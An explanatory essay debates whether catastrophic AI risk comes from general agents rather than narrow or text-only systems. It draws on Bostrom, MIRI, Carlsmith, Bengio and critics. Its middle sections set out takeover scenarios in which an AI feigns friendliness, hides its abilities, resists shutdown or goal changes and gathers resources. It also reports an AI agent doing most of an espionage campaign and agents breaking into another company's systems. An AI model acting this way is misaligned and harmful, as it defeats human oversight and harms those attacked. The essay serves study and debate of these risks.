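# Is artificial general intelligence, rather than narrow or text-only AI, the source of catastrophic risk?

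## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Many people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe think the danger comes from general systems that pursue goals in the world. They think a program that only produces text, or that does a single job well, may do harm but could not cause a catastrophe. Critics dispute nearly every part of this claim, including whether "general intelligence" means anything definite.

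Two uses of AI in hacking show the difference between describing an attack and carrying one out. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how intruders break into a company's network. The chatbot replies that they map the company's systems, look for a weakness, write code to exploit it, steal passwords and copy out the data. The answer may be accurate, but someone would still have to do all of those things before any network was harmed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, a programming tool built on the company's Claude models, to target about thirty organisations and break into a small number of them. The company attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. People picked the targets and built the software that ran the attack. Claude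 then scouted the networks, wrote the exploit code, stole passwords and sorted the stolen data. It did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

Both systems have knowledge of hacking, but Anthropic says the attack depended on three things: the models' general level of capability, their capacity to take one action after another in a loop with little human input, and their access to software tools such as network scanners. The chatbot in the first example has the capability but lacks the loop and the tools. In a later analysis, Anthropic (2026) compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Every observation fitted an existing category, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack and changes course as it goes. This sort of behaviour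 distinguished the most dangerous attackers.

### Models, systems and agents

A language model is a neural network (a layered program that learns from examples) trained to predict the next piece of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In the first stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text. In the next stage, called post-training, developers train the base model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on what human raters prefer or on whether an answer to a mathematical or programming problem is correct. Post-training turns the base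 model into an assistant, or into the core of a system that can work through a long task.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other software. Developers often add "scaffolding", software around the model that lets it plan, pursue goals and interact with its surroundings.

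An agent is a system that chooses and takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. According to the claim, the danger comes from general agents, which are competent in most fields. Claude Code, which acted as an agent in the espionage campaign, is built around a language model. So even if a model is text-only, the system someone builds around it may not be.

### Breadth and autonomy as separate scales

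Narrow AI performs well in one field or a few related ones. A chess engine is the standard example. Superintelligence, at the other extreme, far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Terms like these run together how well a system performs, how widely, and how independently of people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, pull the three apart. Their scheme, from the AI company Google DeepMind, first crosses performance with generality:

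| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
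| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level is its minimum performance across most cognitive tasks, so it may do much better on some of them. In 2023 the leading chatbots already wrote short essays at the "Competent" level, but their overall level was only "Emerging" because they were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. The last column is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standard tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, though they still failed at some simple tasks.

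This scheme has a separate six-level scale for autonomy, which describes how people and the system share the work. At level 0 people do everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool that automates small parts of a task under a person's full control, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when someone asks. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 the AI leads, while people guide it or do parts of the job, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues list misalignment, the pursuit of goals that people did not intend, as a risk that first appears at level 5.

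Some systems rank high on one scale and low on the other. A fully self-driving car needs no driver, yet Morris and colleagues would class it as narrow AI. A chatbot that summarises documents can deal with almost any subject but does nothing until someone asks. The claim about catastrophe concerns systems that rank high on both scales.

The two scales are still correlated. In the scheme's terms, greater capability "unlocks" greater autonomy, because people will hand over more work to a system that does it well. But they don't have to, and a company could build an AGI without letting it act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is based on the same idea. Developers can choose how far an agent acts without its user, even when its capabilities and environment are fixed, and the user's role can range from operator to observer.

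The border between narrow and general AI is less clear than it looks in the table. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow. Bengio and colleagues list its successor, AlphaFold 3, as "general-purpose AI" because researchers can adapt such models to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. General-purpose AI in that sense is any AI that can do a variety of tasks, which is a far lower bar than AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. They criticise the two-way split, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and propose five levels based on the range of tasks that an agent masters. A graded scale suits the question of catastrophe better, because the question is how broad a system would need to be to cause one.

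### Competing definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. The term has since gained many definitions, and their differences over autonomy change what the claim means.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted a charter in 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes autonomy. The company has since become less specific. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not define the term.

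*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as an AGI if it matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its account of cognition comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The definition covers ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and each counts for 10 per cent of a total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition includes planning, meaning the ability to devise a sequence of actions towards a goal, but it leaves out autonomy, so whether the system ever carries out such a sequence in the world does not affect its score.

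Under OpenAI's definition, the claim that AGI is the source of catastrophic risk refers to a system that acts for itself. Under the cognitive definition, it would also cover a system that only sits tests, which is not what most people who make the claim have in mind. The cognitive definition also separates AGI from several of the dangers that people associate with it. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that can attack critical infrastructure and one that can sustain and defend itself indefinitely. The espionage campaign fits this, because a model of the same generation as GPT-5 did most of the work in it, and Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at only 57 per cent in a paper published a month after Anthropic detected the attack. The attackers did not need the abilities that accounted for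 the other 43 points.

Some critics would drop the term AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, argued in 2025 that AGI has no clear definition or timescale, and that this vagueness makes claims about it hard to contest and helps companies attract investment. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to human-level definitions. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so a machine that matched it would not be general either.

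These objections are a serious problem for any law or promise that takes effect "when AGI arrives", because nobody could say when that had happened. They are less of a problem for the argument about catastrophe, which doesn't need the word AGI as long as breadth and autonomy come in degrees and some tasks require a lot of both.

### Loss of control, misuse and catastrophe

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but definitions vary in strictness. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues use it more loosely in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), where it occurs as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026),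 an AI policy practitioner calls the concept "poorly defined to date". The broadest usage covers both a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while gathering resources across the world. The definitions collected in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also differ on how capable the system must be. Some refer to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

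Loss of control can also be active or passive. In the active form, a system circumvents or opposes the people who oversee it. In the passive form, people hand over more and more decisions, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until they can no longer understand or reverse them. This can happen without any resistance from the system. The argument about general agents concerns the active form.

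Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The system may work exactly as its user wishes, and the fault lies in the user's aims. Misuse can overlap with loss of control because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, someone might instruct a system to escape human control. The two usually differ, though, in whether anyone still controls the system.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or never recovers. Some writers instead treat the two as separate categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for example, calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential if recovery is impossible. The espionage campaign was a serious crime but fell far short of a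 catastrophe under either usage.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the argument behind the claim runs as follows.

1. To bring about a catastrophe against human resistance, a system needs ability across many fields.
2. It must also pursue goals by acting in the world.
3. A system that only produces text does not act.
4. A narrow system lacks the necessary breadth.

The danger therefore lies in general agents.

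The claim is about broadly capable systems because people would be expected to fight back. A system that tried to escape control would have to deal with engineers, security teams and eventually governments, and one skill would not be enough to get past them all. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that loss of control would take a combination of capabilities, such as concealing behaviour from overseers, acting autonomously in complex environments and evading attempts to regain control. They add that the system must also be disposed to use its capabilities against people's intentions, and that people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

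The requirement for goals and action reflects the difference between the two hacking examples. A plan harms nobody until a person or system carries it out, and if the plan meets resistance, that person or system has to keep trying. A text model may have broad knowledge without acting on it, and an unbeatable chess engine may have no knowledge outside chess.

If the premises are true, breadth and agency are necessary for this kind of catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that a general agent would cause one. The argument is also about individual systems. A text model connected to software tools, or several narrow programs under one controller, might together have what each lacks alone, so the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "a system".

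The premises also concern only loss of control, and they describe a machine that has to manage without human help, but the conclusion is often stated for catastrophic risk as a whole, which includes misuse. A person who misuses an AI system brings a goal, and can also carry out the actions and supply skills that the system lacks. If a text model gave a competent group the one step it was missing in producing a pathogen, many people might die even though the model had no goal and took no action. The four premises do not rule out a text model or a narrow system contributing that much, so whether one could is a question for evidence.

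Morris and colleagues avoid the mismatch by treating the two kinds of risk separately. They expect most worries about existential risk to arise at the "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" levels of general AI, where a system might deceive its operators to reach a badly specified goal. Below the "Expert" level, and for narrow AI of every level, they think the risks likely come more from how people use the systems, though they do not say that those risks are small.

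A defender of the claim can restrict it to loss of control. This makes the claim easier to defend but leaves open how much of the total danger comes from misuse. In the espionage campaign, an agent did most of the work, which supports the view that agents are more dangerous than chatbots. But people chose the targets, and the agent went back to them for review and further direction. The attackers never lost control, so the campaign was a case of misuse that the restricted claim does not cover.

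## Does catastrophe require ability across many fields?

The first premise is that a system could not overcome human resistance without ability across many fields. The best-known account of which fields matter is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" that would be especially important to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. The table compares these superpowers with what two narrow systems can do.

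| Ability | Use in a takeover | Chess engine | Protein-structure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | None | None |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Only on the chessboard | None |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support | None | None |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, escaping control | None | None |
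| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance | None | One step in some biological research |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the takeover | None | None by itself |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. A program that was merely better than the world's best hacker would fall far short of that.

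### Why one ability would not be enough

Suppose a system could hack better than the rest of the world combined but had no other ability on the list. It could seize computers and shut down services, but its opponents would still control everything else. They could disconnect machines, cut the power to data centres and run essential services by hand. The system could not talk them out of it, hire anyone to stop them or predict their response.

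Members of the reading group argued over a similar case. One worried that a trading program could gather trillions of dollars and give its owners great power. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets and make buyers sign paperwork in person rather than let that happen. Closing the markets would do enormous damage, but a program that can only place orders could not counter it. A third was more concerned about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would be able to deal with the physical world.

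The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that a broadly capable system would leave its opponents fewer moves of this kind. The essay quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that people now lose to chess programs running on a laptop and asks the audience to "extend that idea to the whole world". MIRI thinks a real conflict would be harder for people than chess because the world offers many more possible moves. Defenders might foresee a hundred kinds of attack and miss others. A superintelligence could also prepare many attempts at once, and only one would have to succeed.

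MIRI's argument starts from the leading AI companies' stated aim of building AI general enough to do anything a person can, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. MIRI doubts that such a system would stay at the human level for long. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add processors to a computer far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. The system could also work on improving AI itself. MIRI asks readers to imagine the result, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and never stop working. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to win a conflict because they would have better technology, just as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

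This last step depends mainly on one of Bostrom's six abilities, technology research. But building a weapon from a design takes materials, money, equipment and time. MIRI accepts that a system that thinks ten thousand times faster would not invent ten thousand times faster, because it would have to wait for tests. It suggests that a superintelligence would plan carefully to reduce the number of tests, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms because these can run experiments and build things quickly. It also expects the system to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. MIRI's argument therefore relies on the system having broad abilities, including strategy and deception as well as science, even though technology decides the outcome.

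### How a system could fill its own gaps

A system might not need every ability at the start. Bostrom points out that some narrow skills can produce others, and that an AI with strong AI research skills might build its own social skills. Intelligence amplification differs from the other abilities on the list because a system that can design better AI could in principle give itself, or a successor, any ability that AI can have.

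Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that increasingly helps to improve itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps develops whatever superpowers it still lacks. In the third stage, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly to people and escapes their control if it needs to. Finally, it carries out the plan openly.

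On this account, people can exploit a gap in the system's abilities only while it lasts, and only if they know the system is their opponent. During the first stage, the researchers help the system by supplying computing power and data, and they welcome each new ability as progress. A system that had to fill its gaps during an open conflict would be much worse off, since people could take away its computers.

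A lot therefore depends on how quickly the gaps would close. MIRI thinks AI becomes far better than every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". Its main example is Go, where programs went in one year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called Go an unusual case and said the pattern had not held for chess, mathematics, essay writing or programming. The history of chess supports the commenter, since programs could play complete games by the late 1950s but did not beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

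One participant in the discussion argued that slower progress would change the whole argument. If AI systems about as good as people existed for several years before vastly superhuman ones, they could help with research and defence before the superhuman ones arrived. The participant thought that a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely. Another compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, its keepers will eventually have to rely on lessons they learned when it was too small to burn the city down. The comparison is a good reply to the view that gradual progress removes the danger, but it does not show that those lessons would probably fail. A slow rise would also give an AI's opponents more time to find and use gaps in its abilities, which is what matters for the argument from breadth.

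### What a chess engine and a protein predictor lack

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, has some of the qualities that people fear in an advanced AI. MIRI uses it as an example of goal-oriented behaviour because it plans far ahead, changes its plans when an opponent interferes and never goes easy on an opponent. Yet anyone can stop it by closing the program, and it has no defence against this because it calculates only positions and moves. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, observe that a chess program has no knowledge of the rest of the world, the limits of its own workings or even what the pieces look like. An engine a thousand times stronger would have the same gaps, because nothing in the game gives it information about electricity, people or money.

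Unlike a chess engine, a protein-structure predictor produces information about the physical world that scientists can use. But it has no plan for using a protein, and it can't order materials, run an experiment or persuade a laboratory to run one. People would have to make the plan and carry it out. Whether people might misuse biological design models, which are related tools, is a separate question.

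A system can act by itself in the physical world and still be too narrow to cause a catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which presents AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence, gives the example of a self-driving car. Even if the car drove better than any human, the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it would have so little generality. It might cause a crash, but it could not recruit allies or copy itself to another company's computers.

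### Collusion and successors

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, fit these examples into a general scheme. They divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a tendency to favour some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Developers can limit intelligence by training a system on a small dataset for one task, or by extracting a specialised system from a general one. They think a narrow system with no skill in persuasion or hacking could not escape human control by itself. They say people might operate narrow agents safely if the agents' capabilities are limited enough, but they do not claim that such agents are harmless.

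They make two exceptions. The first is collusion, in which several narrow agents cooperate. For instance, one program that is good at persuasion might get a password from an employee, and another might use it to break into a network.

Collusion would be difficult, though, because the two programs would need a way to communicate and some reason to work towards the same result. One of them would also have to recognise that a password was worth having and that the other program could use it. A truly narrow system would not have this strategic knowledge. If a person or a planning program supplied it, the group would be a broad system made of narrow parts. It is similarly unclear where one system ends and another begins in the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to provide general ability through many specialised services. Checking each program separately might therefore not reveal how much breadth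 a group of them has, but the possibility of collusion does not show that a catastrophe could happen without breadth.

The second exception is a narrow system that builds a more capable successor. A program that excelled at AI research but knew little about people or politics could still produce a general agent. The takeover would still require broad ability, but the first dangerous system would be narrow. This exception is a bigger problem for the claim that people should fear only general AI, because a government that waited for a system to become general before restricting it might find that a specialised program had already done the research needed to build it.

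### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon attack a different part of the argument for existential risk. As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might therefore have making paperclips as its only final goal.

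Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

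Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, programs that play Go at a superhuman level already have a great deal of it, and they threaten nobody. To become a threat, such a program would have to take into account things beyond the board that affect whether it wins, such as electricity, computing power and human opponents. They regard this ability to move from one "frame" to a wider one as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a child does this when they decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning.

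Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis when both premises are read as being about general intelligence. They argue that a system able to see that killing its opponents would help it win should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a more intelligent system would notice everything relevant to its goal but never question the goal itself.

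*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Thinking about bribery, electricity or human psychology can help a machine win at Go, so considering things beyond the game does not require a different kind of intelligence.

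Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the system would reject it as false, much as an intelligent person rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If asked whether to adopt a better goal, it would judge the alternatives by its existing goal, and so would nearly always keep that goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI promises a paperclip maximiser a mountain of paperclips for changing its goal.

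Häggström admits a weakness in this reply: it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the two sides dispute. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow. Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, because philosophers dispute every part. But it cannot be ruled out, so Häggström concludes that it lowers the risk without removing it, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10 per cent.

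Häggström's argument is stronger. Müller and Cannon show that a general system could reflect on its goals, but people would be safe only if that reflection reliably led to goals that spare them. Reflection is not that reliable in humans, some of whom think at length and then do terrible things. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that these might persuade a superintelligent being.

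Their paper also does little to weaken the premise about breadth. It explains clearly why a Go program is harmless and what it would need to gain before it became dangerous. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly, and say this is perhaps a catastrophic risk.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint, that Bostrom uses three conceptions of intelligence. Two of these are the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable on a single scale. The single scale would be a poor basis for the argument from breadth, because Stockfish could then become dangerous just by moving up it. The list of six abilities avoids this problem, since a system can have a lot of one ability and none of another.

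### Is AGI a scientific category?

Other critics reject the term AGI altogether. Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). If he is right, laws written for AGI could take attention away from the systems people actually use.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Arthur Cerf in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026) that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". Jordan does not mind people discussing it now and then but thinks it has done real harm as the dominant way of talking about AI. He also disputes an argument attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to this argument, scientists have worked out how the brain functions and can reproduce it in silicon. They can then make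 any number of copies and combine what the copies learn, and the resulting exponential growth leads to superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

The first step is doubtful, but the case for danger does not depend on it. MIRI holds nearly the opposite view, that engineers "grow" neural networks without understanding how they work and so cannot control them. Jordan is wrong to dismiss the step about copying, because companies routinely run many copies of one trained model at the same time. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this among AI's advantages over people. It is much less certain that combining what the copies learn would produce exponential growth.

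Cerf also asked about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Jordan blamed bad engineering, saying that OpenAI let its agents do anything, while chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. Jordan thinks it is science fiction to conclude that the agents were self-aware and looking for a way to destroy humanity.

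That is a fair criticism of some reactions to the incident, but the argument from breadth concerns what a system can do, whether or not it is self-aware, and these agents could break into another company's computers. Bad engineering is also one way a more capable system might get loose, so Jordan's explanation gives little reassurance about the next one. Researchers can measure hacking, persuasion and AI research separately, so the argument can be made without the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", which Mueller and Jordan may well be right to consider poor scientific categories.

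### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raise the objection with the most practical importance. They think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools under human control.

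They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people deciding to adopt those products. Each has its own speed limit, so they expect major economic and social effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. Meanwhile, controlling AI would become a growing part of many jobs, and even a brilliant system would have only as much power as people and organisations chose to give it.

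History gives this view some support. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom points to the great physical power that people gained from a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. One member of the reading group added that human intelligence had not changed enough over the past 20,000 years to explain the enormous growth in human abilities. Most of that growth came from accumulated culture, such as writing, farming and tools.

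Bostrom's list is a partial answer to this objection, because most of the abilities on it are ways of getting power. A system that can earn money, win people over or break into computers does not need an institution to grant it access. In the espionage campaign, for instance, the agent stole the passwords it needed, although most of the targets kept the attackers out.

MIRI adds that institutions may not want to strictly limit how much power they give an AI. A superintelligence buried underground with no network connection might be safe, but it would be useless. Companies build AI because they want it to have large effects, so they have a reason to give it the access those effects require.

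Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to say that intelligence does not automatically turn into power. Their confidence that institutions will keep control is harder to justify, because it depends on their forecast that change will be slow. They reject scenarios in which AI improves very fast, and describe their essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. If a system became much better at hacking and persuasion within months, institutions that took decades to adapt to earlier technologies might not respond in time.

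### A sharp line or a threshold

The argument from breadth does not need a sharp line between narrow and general AI. A system trying to escape control would need enough of the abilities that matter in a conflict, but it could be poor at many other things people can do, such as judging a painting or following a film. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that people could lose adequate control of AI before it surpasses them in every cognitive field. More limited systems may be hard to control if people deploy them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions.

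Human-level generality would not be enough either. A well-educated adult would count as generally intelligent under most definitions of AGI, but could not take over the world alone. A system at that level would be a serious opponent only if it also had another advantage, such as great speed, many copies or outstanding strategic skill.

Bostrom proposes a threshold that requires very little breadth of ability. He asks what abilities an agent would need to take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, alert to existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. Human intelligence appears to be enough, as do some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. But the argument from breadth is about a system that has opponents, and each ability such a system lacks gives them a chance to intervene.

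The threshold therefore depends on the defenders as well as the system. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems to produce important effects at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens when AI improves faster than the means of control, and it would also widen if AI stayed the same while the means of control decayed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that there is no agreed way to measure either quantity, so the formula helps organise questions but cannot give a probability of disaster. They add that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have spare capacity.

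Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that experts have reached no consensus on which combination of capabilities, or what level of them, would make loss of control possible. They list persuasion as a candidate. Uuk and colleagues also include it, because a system that can change people's minds could use that skill to evade their control. Most leading developers now test new models for capabilities of this kind.

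Developers can keep a system further below the threshold without knowing exactly where it is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the system's knowledge to one field, narrowing the range of actions open to it or limiting how far ahead it can plan. The first removes breadth directly, while the other two leave the system's knowledge intact but limit what it can do with it.

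## Does catastrophe require a system that pursues goals?

The second premise is that a catastrophe also requires a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, because a system could know enough to overcome human resistance and never try to. Few people would deliberately give an AI the goal of taking over, so anyone who fears a takeover has to explain where that goal would come from. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different goals would share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

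### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that an AI system with harmless goals may still do harm. He claims that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expects almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources.

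Bostrom (2012) generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An example is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

1. The agent will calculate more digits if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival.
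2. It will calculate more digits if it still wants to, so it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal.
3. Better reasoning and better technology would speed up the work, so it has a reason to improve both.
4. More matter and energy would allow it to build more computers.
5. People could switch it off, and they use matter and energy that it could use. If it could get rid of them at an acceptable cost, it would have a reason to do so.

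The agent doesn't need hatred or a survival instinct to do any of this, which is why Bostrom dislikes the word "drive." People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file them.

A modest goal might not prevent the problem. An agent that only had to make 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then keep gathering resources to recount them, because each check would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would do this only if it gave up nothing to get the resources and had no better use for its time.

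Bostrom accepts that an agent facing others of similar power may find that expanding is not worth the resources, or that somebody else already owns everything. Cooperation could also be the best way to achieve its goal. The pi calculator might treat people well for as long as this produced more digits, then destroy them once it expected that to produce more. If so, good behaviour from a weak agent would reveal little about how it would behave when it was strong.

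In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a separate objection to the second step. They argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not neglecting any goal it has. Even if they are right, an agent that happened to keep its goal would still have reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources.

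### What makes a system dangerous

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of system these arguments apply to. It has advanced capability, meaning it outperforms the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It is capable of agentic planning, meaning it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness, meaning its model is good enough for it to predict what would happen if it gained or lost power over people.

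Carlsmith deliberately doesn't require AGI, and allows the "system" to consist of many smaller ones working together. The three properties still exclude many systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans ahead, but it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it doesn't choose its words to promote an objective. Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness is whether a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Today's chatbots can discuss that question sensibly, but a dangerous system would also have to use the answer in its own plans.

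Carlsmith argues that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work to defeat the clean-up. A system that does not seek power could do great harm with the power it already has, but it would not fight to keep that power when people intervened, so Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why they would fail to contain the problem.

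Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses complicate the second premise, because they have no goals but spread despite every effort to stop them. The premise is therefore too strong if it covers every catastrophe that people resist. Passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back, doesn't require a system with goals either. The premise is most convincing for active loss of control, where a system may foresee countermeasures and sabotage them. A pathogen can't do this, although it may evolve resistance to a vaccine.

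*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides the dangerous combination differently, into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A base model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text has no such preferences, but post-training typically gives it some. The table applies their definitions to five systems.

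| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very low: chooses legal moves | High, but only within the game | Superhuman in one game |
| Protein-structure predictor | Very low: outputs a predicted shape | None: learns to match data | Very high in one field |
| Base model | Low: outputs text | Little or none of its own, but can imitate someone with a goal | Broad |
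| Chat assistant without tools | Low to moderate: sends text to a person who may act on it | Moderate: training favours some kinds of answer | Broad |
| Coding agent with internet access | High: runs code, changes files, contacts other computers | High while it works on a task | Broad, and especially strong in programming |

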